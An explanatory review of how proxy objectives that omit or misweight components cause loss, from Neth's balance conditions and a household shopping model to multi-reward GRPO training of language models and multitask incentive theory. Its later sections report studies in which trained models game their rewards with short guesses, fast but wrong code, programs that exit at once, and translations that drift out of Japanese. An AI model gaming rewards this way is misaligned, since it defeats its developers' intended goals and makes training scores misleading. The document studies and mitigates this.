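Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a lowest possible value. If every state is worth at least m, then the set of affordable states worth at least m contains all the affordable states. Since the condition ignores floors, this set extends downwards forever and can't be compact. Neth illustrates this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which converts every value to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the states. Compactness now fails, even though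 the best outcome and the outcome of maximising happiness are unchanged.

Neth considers this implausible, because a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Objectives without such limits also cause problems for theories of decision-making under uncertainty.

A different model also suggests that limits on value do not remove the danger. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment and maximises a proxy, while the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. They prove a lower bound on how much information the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. The bound becomes very large when any particular outcome is rarely achievable, because the designer then has to specify many acceptable alternatives. Their main theorem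 assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward. The model has no components or budget, so it doesn't show which things people value would be lost.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth replaces Compactness with Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. By Theorem 1, maximising the proxy leaves every omitted component at its lowest possible value. Under Minimal Balance, no best outcome does this, so maximising the proxy cannot produce a best outcome.

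To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth compares the components to people bargaining over a fixed amount of resources. The true objective represents the best agreement for everyone, while the proxy represents the best agreement for the people present. Minimal Balance then requires only that the best agreement for everyone gives something to at least one absent person.

Falling short of the best outcome may be acceptable if things still improve, but under the stronger condition, Actual Balance, they eventually become worse than they are today.

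In the example of happiness and beauty, the starting point determines whether Actual Balance holds:

| Starting point (happiness, beauty) | True value at the start | True value after maximising happiness | Change | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 | Holds |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 | Fails |

The best outcome has equal amounts of happiness and beauty and is worth 6.64, so Minimal Balance holds in both cases. No outcome without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so a world already worth 6 could gain at most 0.64 but would lose at least 1.75 if it ended up with no beauty.

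Even from (2, 2), the robot destroys most of the value it creates. It can raise happiness to 4 without touching beauty, which brings the true value to 6. It then gives up both units of beauty for another 0.25 units of happiness. Stopping it when the budget ran out would have kept a gain of 2 instead of 0.25.

Neth's conditions need much less information about value than Compactness does. Actual Balance depends only on how people rank the states, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Squeezing the true objective into the range from 0 to 1, as Neth does, therefore doesn't change whether either condition holds. It also follows that neither condition can show how large a loss will be. Starting from (3, 3), the original objective falls by 29%, but the squeezed version falls only from 0.998 to 0.986.

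Neth argues that Actual Balance is plausible using the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications and stops caring whether they are significant. If its papers currently have some significance, the department might gain from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant. But no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing significance altogether. This is convincing for a department that already does worthwhile research, but less so for one that publishes almost nothing or whose papers are already insignificant, because it has less to lose.

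All these results concern the state reached at the end of optimisation. Neth notes that they do not show how quickly the omitted components fall, which would require stronger assumptions about the path optimisation takes. In practice, an optimiser may lack enough control over the world to drive every omitted component to its minimum, though Neth thinks it would be unwise to rely on this.

### From a missing weight to a small one

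Giving a component too low a weight can do much less harm than leaving it out. Suppose the designers of the recommendation system add diversity and well-being to the proxy at half the weight of revenue and engagement quality. With this cost, each component's level is proportional to its weight, so revenue and engagement quality are each at 6.3, and diversity and well-being are each at 3.2. The true value is 19.0, only 5% below the best. Even a weight of one tenth raises the true value to 15.5, from 14.1 when diversity and well-being are omitted.

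A proxy that includes every component can do worse than one that leaves something out. Cross and colleagues discuss a true objective of 2a + b and a proxy of a + 2b, which has the weights the wrong way round. If a² + b² can be at most 1, the highest possible value of the true objective is 2.24. Maximising the proxy gives a true value of 1.79, while maximising a alone gives 2.00. Omitting the less important component is better here than giving it four times its proper weight relative to the other.

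Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy that includes every component can lead to the worst achievable state only if that state lies on the Pareto frontier. This requires an unusual set of achievable states, such as a tilted rhombus. It can't happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if the budget allows any component to rise above its floor, because the worst state then has every component at its floor, and using the spare budget would improve it.

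### A shopping model with mistaken weights

The SatisfIA project studies AI agents that try to meet an aspiration instead of maximising a score. Its work appears in Heitzig (2024), in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, which includes a model by Jobst Heitzig and Simon Dima of an agent that shops for a household. The agent divides a budget B among k goods. If it buys xⱼ units of good j, the household's true utility is

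U = v₁ log x₁ + v₂ log x₂ + … + vₖ log xₖ

where vⱼ is how much the household values good j. The agent doesn't know these weights and uses estimates wⱼ in their place. Its proxy therefore has the right components and the right shape, and only the weights can be wrong.

Let fⱼ be the share of the budget that goes to good j. At price pⱼ, the agent can buy xⱼ = Bfⱼ/pⱼ units. The logarithm separates the price from the share, so prices affect how many units the household gets but not how the agent should divide the budget. A little more spending on good j adds utility in proportion to vⱼ/fⱼ. The best split equalises these marginal returns, so each good's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight. Let V be the sum of the true weights and W the sum of the estimates. The agent should spend a share vⱼ/V of the budget on good j, but it spends wⱼ/W.

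The household's loss is the difference between its utility under the two divisions:

Loss = V × D, where D = Σⱼ (vⱼ/V) log[(vⱼ/V)/(wⱼ/W)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true shares and the estimated ones. It is zero if the estimated shares are correct, even if every estimate is too high by the same factor.

Heitzig and Dima plot a case with two goods, A and B. The true weights are 3 and 6, so the agent should spend a third of the budget on A and two thirds on B. The estimated weights are 0.2 and 1.2, so it spends one seventh on A and six sevenths on B. Underspending on A loses 3 log(7/3), or 2.54 units of utility, and overspending on B gains 6 log(9/7), or 1.51, for a net loss of 1.03.

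The loss in utility is easier to interpret as an equivalent budget cut. Cutting the budget to e^(−D) of its size and then dividing it correctly would cause the same loss. Here D is about 0.115, so the mistaken weights do as much harm as losing 11% of the budget.

The loss depends strongly on how far an estimate falls below the true weight. Suppose there are two goods with true weights of 1 each, so that each should get half the budget:

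| Share spent on the underweighted good | Loss in utility | Equivalent cut in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.04 | 2% |
| 25% | 0.29 | 13% |
| 10% | 1.02 | 40% |
| 1% | 3.23 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 5.52 | 94% |

Small errors in the estimated weight do little harm. As the estimate approaches zero, the loss grows slowly but without limit, and each further tenfold cut in the share adds about 2.3. Omitting a good is equivalent to setting its estimated weight to exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite.

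This infinite loss comes from the logarithm, which makes having none of a good infinitely bad. If two goods were each worth log(1 + x) instead and the budget bought 10 units, omitting one would reduce the true value only from 3.58 to 2.40. Theorem 2 similarly assumes that the true value can fall without limit as the omitted component falls. Neither model supports the conclusion that omitting a component people can manage without causes unlimited loss.

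Overestimating one component's weight can do more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a household values ten goods equally and an agent spends its budget. If the agent underestimates one good's weight by a factor of ten, the household loses the equivalent of 13% of its budget. If the agent overestimates the weight by a factor of ten, it spends more than half the budget on that good and splits the rest among the other nine, and the loss is equivalent to 34% of the budget.

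### When a higher proxy score stops helping

Heitzig and Dima also simulate the model with random errors. They draw the true weights at random and multiply each by a random factor to get its estimate. The logarithm of that factor is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the error level. A typical estimate is too high or too low by a factor of about 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 20 at σ = 3.

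For small errors and many goods, they calculate that the average loss is roughly proportional to σ² and to the number of goods. The total weight V also grows with the number of goods, so the budget cut that would cause the same loss depends mainly on σ, and is about 12% at σ = 0.5.

A proxy can still be useful even if it leads to a worse division of the budget than the best one. One test of this generates many random divisions of the budget, ranks them by estimated utility and compares the ranking with the true utility, averaged over many sets of weights.

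At σ = 1, average true utility rises all the way up the ranking. It is about −50 for a division one fifth of the way up and about −37 for the top one. The agent does best on average by choosing the highest-scoring division, even though that division is often not the best for the household.

At σ = 3, the average true utility rises until about the 95th percentile of the ranking and then falls sharply, so an agent would do better on average by choosing the division at the 95th percentile than the top one. With errors this large, the estimates often give a few goods nearly all of the weight, so the highest-scoring divisions leave very little for the other goods. When the true utility is logarithmic, this makes it very low.

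The decline is steeper when there are few goods and when their true weights are similar. Heitzig and Dima suggest that the number of goods may matter because they sample divisions at random, and with many goods, few random divisions come close to maximising either the estimated or the true utility. The simulations may therefore understate the decline that would occur if an agent searched directly for the highest estimated utility.

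The agent in these simulations also treats its estimates as correct. Heitzig and Dima expect that an agent that knew how the errors arose and adjusted its estimates accordingly would not show this decline. An agent that misjudged the size of its errors might still show it.

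## Why the components that are easiest to raise take over

Even when a proxy measures every component, an optimiser may neglect some of them because others are easier to raise. Armstrong makes this point about a machine that maximises a probability-weighted sum of possible rewards. Suppose the machine gives a 90% probability to a reward it can raise by 1 point an hour, and 10% to one it can raise by 20. An hour spent on the first adds 0.9 points in expectation and an hour on the second adds 2, so the machine spends all its time on the second.

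This can happen even when the correct reward isn't unusually difficult to raise. If there are many candidates, some will happen to be easy to raise, and Armstrong expects the effort to go to the easy ones that are not too improbable. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize's value.

Diminishing returns limit how much an easier component takes over, just as they limit the effect of weights. Suppose two components have equal weight, but one takes a tenth as much effort per unit to raise. An optimiser will put all its effort into the easier one if the score rises linearly with each component, 91% if it rises with the square root, and half if it rises with the logarithm.

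Favouring the easy component is sometimes right. If an hour of teaching raises reading scores ten times as much as it raises music scores, and people value a point of each equally, the school should spend more time on reading. Favouring the easy component does harm when the proxy gives a point of it more weight than it is worth.

Armstrong's remedy is to put all the rewards on a common scale. If the best possible hour on each reward counts as 1 point, the more probable reward is worth 0.9 points an hour and the other 0.1. Armstrong says every standard way of rescaling introduces small distortions but removes this problem. A commenter noted that changing a reward's scale has the same effect as changing its weight, so rescaling helps only if the new weights are closer to what people want.

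### Training a language model on several rewards

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Many developers add up several scores, called rewards, such as one for a correct answer, one for following a format and one for brevity. Each reward measures one component of the objective, and the sum is the proxy.

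The probabilities of the different kinds of answer must add up to one, so a model that guesses more often must work problems out less often.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight.
2. A program adds up the rewards for each answer to get its total, R.
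3. The program subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation, σ. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (R − average)/σ.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones. Larger advantages have larger effects.

Only reward differences within a group affect the advantages. If every answer earns the format reward, the group's average rises by the same amount as each answer's total, so the advantages stay the same.

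### Differences in scale

When rewards vary by different amounts, the advantage mostly follows the one that varies most. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for very large groups, assuming K uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations σ₁, …, σ_K.

- The variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, so σ = √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²).
- The covariance of reward i with the total is σᵢ², because the other rewards contribute nothing to it.
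- Dividing the total by σ to get the advantage also divides this covariance by σ, which leaves σᵢ²/σ.
- The advantage has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between reward i and the advantage is therefore σᵢ²/σ divided by σᵢ, which is σᵢ/σ.

If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, σ is about 1.005. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.995 with the more variable reward and 0.0995 with the other. The square of the first correlation is about 0.99, so the more variable reward accounts for 99% of the variation in the training signal.

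Correlation between the rewards changes the result. If Xᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards, its correlation with the advantage is (σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ). If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 and a correlation of −0.5, the less variable reward has a correlation of about −0.42 with the advantage, so training tends to lower it. With these standard deviations, this reversal occurs whenever the correlation between the rewards is below −0.1. It could not occur if the standard deviations were equal.

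A reward's standard deviation depends on its units and on how much the model's current answers differ in that reward. For a reward of 0 or 1 that the model earns with probability p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a format reward that the model earns half the time, and about 0.1 for a correctness reward that it earns 1% of the time. Although the two rewards have the same range and weight, their correlations with the advantage are 0.98 and 0.20.

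Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately, by subtracting its group average and dividing by its standard deviation, before summing the results. If the K rewards are uncorrelated, each then has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 when there are two.

One experiment trained three models, each with roughly 3 billion parameters, to translate English into Japanese using two rewards. These were BLEURT, an automatic measure of how well a translation matches a reference, and a readability score for Japanese text. The readability score varied more than BLEURT throughout training. GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model, judged whether each trained model's translations were better than the untrained model's.

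| Model | Training | Accuracy (BLEURT) | Readability | Wins against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| Llama | GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama | Separate normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50% |
| Sarashina | GRPO on the sum | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina | Separate normalisation | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
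| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50% |
| Qwen | GRPO on the sum | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen | Separate normalisation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Training with GRPO on the sum raised readability and lowered accuracy for all three models. For Sarashina and Qwen, the judge still preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's, so lower accuracy did not always make the translations worse overall. Increasing the number of answers sampled per question from two to six made the imbalance worse for Sarashina, raising readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowering accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64.

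Llama's Japanese translations became worse because the readability score was also high for plain English. The model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese at all. The same happened with Chinese: 69% of Llama's outputs after GRPO training were not in Chinese, compared with 15% before training and 6% with separate normalisation. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, the figure for GRPO fell to 1%. The judge preferred GRPO's translations 33.2% of the time without the penalty and 71.5% with it. For separate normalisation, the figures were 71.7% and 74.0%. Most of the harm to Llama's Chinese translations therefore came from a flaw in one reward, and separate normalisation mainly limited how much the model learned to exploit it.

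The exact form of normalisation seems to matter less than getting the scales roughly right. Ichihara and colleagues also tried estimating each reward's average and standard deviation once from older data and keeping them fixed during training. This worked almost as well, but it needs a separate calibration step, and the right values can differ between kinds of text.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with speech synthesis in *FlowTTS-GRPO*. Their rewards measured similarity to a speaker's voice, how accurately a speech recogniser could transcribe the result, and sound quality. The three rewards had different standard deviations, so a weighted sum did not give each one its intended influence. They fixed this by dividing each reward by its standard deviation across the training batch.

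Summing rewards before normalising them can also discard information. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) give an example in which a group has two answers, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. An answer that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues do, which gives an answer that earns both rewards +1.41. It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. In five runs training a small model to call software tools, GDPO ended with higher scores than GRPO for both correctness and format.

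### Differences in ease

Putting rewards on the same scale does not make them equally easy to earn. Suppose the model solves a question in one of every four serious attempts. One reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and another gives 1 point for a short one. In a group of eight answers, the model writes four full solutions, one of which is correct, and four short guesses, all wrong. The table shows the advantage of each answer under three ways of combining the rewards.

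| Answers | Rewards summed | Rewards normalised separately | Brevity counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 full solution, correct | +0.77 | +1.65 | +2.65 |
| 3 full solutions, wrong | −1.29 each | −1.38 each | −0.38 each |
| 4 bare guesses, wrong | +0.77 each | +0.62 each | −0.38 each |
| Total for all full solutions | −3.10 | −2.49 | +1.51 |

When the rewards are summed, the correct solution gets the same credit as a wrong guess, and the three failed solutions pull the total credit for full solutions well below zero. Training on this group makes the model less likely to work the problem out. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct solution much more credit because correct answers are rare, but the failed solutions still outweigh it. If all four full solutions had been wrong, the correctness reward would have been the same for every answer and would have had no influence.

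Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this can lead to a complete takeover. Their mathematical model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy being trained chooses among three actions:

- One action earns nothing.
- The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary reward with probability η.
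- The hard action earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ, and nothing if it fails.

The expected sum is 1 + η for the easy action and 2η + (1 − η)ρ for the hard one. The difference is (1 − η)(1 − ρ), so the easy action has the higher expected sum whenever η and ρ are both below 1. Li and colleagues show that GRPO, averaged over sampling randomness, then drives the probability of the easy action towards 1 from any starting point. This result holds for every rule that treats the rewards interchangeably, gives more for one success than for none and never penalises an additional success.

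In the worked example, η is 0.1, ρ is 0.9, and the policy starts with a 45% chance of taking the hard action and a 5% chance of taking the easy one. The easy action still takes over, because its expected sum is 1.10 and the hard action's is 1.01. If the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, the easy action is worth 0.19 and the hard one 0.83. Switching from the hard action to the easy one therefore raises the proxy by 9% but reduces the true value by 77%.

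GRPO is working correctly here, since the easy action has the higher expected sum. A policy's expected reward is linear in the probabilities of its actions, so the result is a corner solution. The takeover is not always harmful. With true weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it does harm only if ρ is above one ninth. Below that, the hard action fails so often that the easy one is the better choice.

### Experiments with an easy reward and a hard one

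Li and colleagues tested the prediction on hard mathematics problems and on programming. The mathematics reward gave credit for a correct answer and for using fewer than 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In programming, the model earned an extra reward if its code ran in under 60 milliseconds. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. A problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct.

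| Rewards used in training | Mathematics solved | Average length (tokens) | Programming solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.6% | 497 | 45.9% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 59.3% |
| Correctness and brevity or speed, summed | 22.0% | 9 | 35.0% |
| The same two, normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 37.2% |
| Brevity or speed counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 59.5% |

When trained on the summed rewards, the model stopped reasoning and gave a guess of about nine tokens. It still solved more mathematics problems than before training, but only about a third as many as the model trained on correctness alone. In programming it did worse than before training, because it wrote programs that were fast but wrong. Normalising the rewards separately made almost no difference in either case, because both rewards were already 0 or 1 and there was no mismatch of units to correct.

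Lowering the weight on the easy reward did not reliably stop it from taking over. In another test, the auxiliary reward was for giving a negative final answer, which is correct for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for negative answers, the 4-billion-parameter model learned to solve problems normally, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model gave negative answers almost every time. It solved 4% of the problems, compared with 48% when it trained on correctness alone.

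Because GRPO normalises rewards within each group, giving the easy component a small weight offers little protection. In the group of eight above, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would give the full solutions a total advantage of +0.88, so training would favour them. But if all eight answers are wrong, the four short ones earn 0.1 for brevity and the four full solutions earn 0. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if brevity had a weight of 0.9. The full solutions now have a total advantage of −4, which more than cancels the total from four groups like the first. If a model often fails on every attempt, training therefore pushes it strongly towards the easy reward, whatever that reward's weight.

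Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, would preserve the small weight. In their main comparison, Li and colleagues tried such a version only with equal weights, and it collapsed like the others.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues found a similar collapse with three rewards in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, giving equal weight to accuracy, format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. Short, well-formatted wrong answers quickly became the most common kind. As they spread, fewer groups contained a correct answer, which further weakened the training signal for accuracy.

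A search agent shows the same pattern over a longer period. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a document collection. The reward was a weighted sum of five components: overlap with the correct answer, use of the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Around step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8% of test questions on average. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The agent made about one search per question and drew on the retrieved text in about 88% of its answers, so it looked efficient and well-grounded while giving more wrong answers.

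The run collapsed at step 1,302, when answers became so long that the program cut them off. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit was not the main cause. This is one project's experience, so it is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons. Verma also reports that the project at first chose between versions of the agent using only about 36 questions per dataset, too few to separate versions of similar quality.

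The search agent also failed without the extra rewards. When Verma trained it on answer overlap alone, it made many useless searches and collapsed at around step 600.

### Making the easy reward depend on the hard one

When one reward is easier to raise than another, the most effective remedy has been to count the easy reward only when the hard one passes a threshold. Liu and colleagues recommend this in *GDPO*, even though their own method normalises each reward separately. They found that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often optimises mainly for it regardless of the weights. Adding the threshold gave better results on the objective they wanted to prioritise than increasing its weight did.

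Li and colleagues use the formula P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ), where P is the primary reward, A is the auxiliary reward and λ is positive. With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. They prove that, in their model, GRPO with this formula converges to the hard action whenever ρ is above zero. In the mathematics experiment, training with the formula produced answers 44% shorter than training on correctness alone, but solved about 5 percentage points fewer of the problems.

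Someone must first decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues suggest training the model briefly on each reward separately and choosing the one that changes its behaviour least, because exploiting a loophole usually requires behaviour that the untrained model almost never shows. Correctness changed the model least in all their experiments, but they acknowledge that a reward with little effect on the model may not match the true objective. The method also assumes that one reward deserves priority.

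Verma uses a smoother version that multiplies the four secondary components by a factor based on how much an answer overlaps with the correct one. The factor is 0 when there is no overlap, 0.31 when the overlap score is 0.5, and 0.73 when it is 1. A version without this factor kept training but performed worse.

If the model almost never earns the hard reward, none of these formulas gives it much to learn from. A group of eight wrong answers gets eight zeros, so all the advantages are zero. Verma suggests training the model on worked examples first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

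### Changing the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues keep the sum but change its weights during training. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, multiplies three factors to set each reward's weight. The factors are larger when the reward lags behind the others, fluctuates a lot or has stopped improving. As the format and length rewards approached their maximum in the mathematics experiment, the method moved weight from them to accuracy. The table shows average scores on three sets of test problems.

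| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

On these figures, the model trained with fixed weights has the higher equal-weight average, which is what its training was meant to raise. Adaptive weights gave a better result only because accuracy matters more than format or length, so the problem with the fixed sum was mostly that it weighted the three rewards equally. Yuan and colleagues instead describe fixed weights as a trap that stops training from reaching better-balanced results.

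Giving accuracy a fixed weight twice that of each other reward helped less, with accuracy at 45.9. Adaptive weights that started from the same proportions gave 57.4, or 60.2 when the method kept favouring accuracy throughout.

Separate normalisation worked much better for Yuan and colleagues than for Li and colleagues. With fixed equal weights, GDPO reached an accuracy of 52.5, compared with 37.5 for GRPO, and adding adaptive weights raised it to 57.2. The difference is probably because Yuan and colleagues' model succeeded more often. It could already solve more than half of its test problems, so many groups would have contained a correct answer for normalisation to amplify. Li and colleagues' model began by solving fewer than 8% of its problems in four attempts.

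The severity of the collapse in this experiment depended on the training algorithm, GRPO, as well as on the sum. PPO, an older method that compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards of other answers, reached an accuracy of 54.3 with fixed equal weights. That is slightly below the untrained model's accuracy but far above what GRPO reached.

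### Cases without a takeover

Summed rewards do not always produce an imbalance. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on a weighted sum of seven rewards. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four coding tests.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
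| 3 billion | 41.9 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| 7 billion | 47.6 | 47.3 | 48.9 |

Correctness improved at three of the four model sizes and barely changed at the fourth. Separate normalisation made a noticeable difference only for the largest model.

The design of the rewards probably explains this. A program needs valid syntax to compile, must compile before it can run, and must run before it can pass its tests, so earning the easy rewards is a step towards the hard one. Passing the tests also has the largest weight, 0.60 out of 1.50. Only programs that pass receive the reward for speed, whereas in the programming experiment by Li and colleagues a wrong program could earn it too.

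Hu and colleagues' own method did better than both, scoring 51.5 with the largest model. It keeps the sum of the rewards and changes only the number GRPO divides it by, using the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. This multiplies every advantage in a group by the same amount, so the gain must come from changing how much each group counts in training, not from rebalancing the rewards within a group. Some of the improvement in other studies of normalisation could have a similar source.

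Yuan and colleagues also found little imbalance when they trained models on scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. These scores were highly correlated, so an answer that scored higher on one usually scored higher on the others. With fixed equal weights, all three scores rose by 17 to 24 points for the Qwen3 model. Switching to adaptive weights raised the overall average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

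Even accuracy and format don't always conflict. When Yuan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker model, on the same three mathematics rewards, fixed equal weights raised its accuracy from 8.5 to 15.9, and adaptive weights raised it to 18.6.

The easiest reward to raise is sometimes correctness rather than format or brevity. *SAW* (2026) reports that in training on tool calls, correctness levelled off quickly while format kept changing. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that in image classification, a format reward that reaches its maximum early overwhelms the accuracy signal. But GRPO subtracts the average reward, so the format reward cancels out once every answer earns it. Any harm must come earlier, while only some answers earn it, or from changes in behaviour that persist afterwards.

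### Conflict between rewards

Two rewards conflict when improving one requires giving up some of the other, however well training works. Checking whether the model could have done well on both can distinguish conflict from one reward being easier to raise. In the mathematics experiment by Li and colleagues, a model trained on correctness alone solved 63.4% of problems, while one trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards solved 22.0%. A model rewarded for brevity only when its answer was correct solved 58.1% and still gave much shorter answers. Conflict between correctness and brevity therefore explains at most about 5 of the 41 percentage points lost under the sum, and the rest of the loss was avoidable.

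Scale was also the larger problem in Japanese translation. When Ichihara and colleagues trained the Sarashina model on accuracy alone, it reached an accuracy of 0.70. When they trained it on both rewards with separate normalisation, it reached 0.69 and readability also improved. GRPO on the sum of the rewards improved readability more, but reached an accuracy of only 0.62. The two methods therefore represent different points on a trade-off, but the model could clearly make modest gains in readability with little loss of accuracy.

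Separate normalisation cannot remove a real conflict between rewards. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions, using a quality score that tends to be higher for long answers and a length reward that is highest near the length of a reference answer. For Llama, GRPO raised the quality score from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.37. Separate normalisation left them at 5.28 and 0.42, so training achieved very little, though Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when both rewards matter.

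Normalised rewards can cancel. Suppose two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third answer earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives no signal. Normalising the rewards separately, which Liu and colleagues suggest would recover a signal, does not do so when the rewards have equal weights, because each answer's normalised score on one reward is exactly the negative of its normalised score on the other. The advantages become non-zero only if the designer gives one reward more weight.

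When no answer can earn both rewards, a designer has to choose between them. Li and colleagues tested this by rewarding programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do. Training on the sum of the correctness and speed rewards produced programs that exited immediately, and the share of problems the 4-billion-parameter model solved fell to 10.8%. Giving credit for speed only to correct programs kept that share at 58.5% by making the speed reward impossible to earn. This was the right choice because the speed reward was worthless, but if people had valued both rewards, it would have sacrificed speed entirely.

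In practice, components often conflict only partly. In the mathematics tests that Yuan and colleagues used, the hardest problems came from the AIME, an American competition, and often needed more reasoning than the length limit allowed. Replacing fixed weights with adaptive ones raised accuracy on these problems from 6.8 to 32.0 but lowered the length score from 93.4 to 41.8. Better weights can change the balance between accuracy and length, but doing well on both would require shorter solutions or a higher limit.

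## Evidence from people paid or rated on only some of their tasks

Employees also divide limited effort among several kinds of work, and their pay often depends on only some of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates the problem with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to drop creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests. Standard economic models of incentives supported the case for test-based pay because they gave the worker only one task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model in which the worker has several.

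### A worker with two tasks

Suppose a teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills, which tests measure, and effort e₂ into higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of e₁. Effort costs the teacher C(e₁, e₂), expressed in money, so the teacher maximises αe₁ − C(e₁, e₂). The cost is lowest at some positive amount of both kinds of effort, because most people would rather do some work than none and many care about doing it well. A teacher paid only a fixed wage (α = 0) therefore teaches both.

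Let C₁ and C₂ be the costs of one more unit of each kind of effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which these marginal costs rise with effort on the same task, and C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the teacher's time or energy, as components compete for a shared budget.

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, derive the effect of raising α:

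1. The teacher adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. This gives C₁ = α for the measured task and C₂ = 0 for the unmeasured one.
2. After a small rise in α, C₂ must still be zero. The changes in effort therefore satisfy C₁₂de₁ + C₂₂de₂ = 0, or de₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)de₁.
3. C₁ must rise by as much as α, so C₁₁de₁ + C₁₂de₂ = dα. Substituting for de₂ gives de₁/dα = C₂₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).
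4. Both C₂₂ and C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² are positive if the cost function is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Effort on the measured task therefore rises. If C₁₂ is positive, effort on the unmeasured task falls.

For example, suppose the teacher would choose 10 units of each kind of effort on a fixed wage, and the cost of departing from this by a units of e₁ and b units of e₂ is ½a² + ½b² + ½ab. At α = 3, the teacher puts 14 units into basic skills and 8 into higher-order thinking. Total effort rises from 20 to 22 units, as supporters of test-based pay expected, but effort on the unmeasured task falls.

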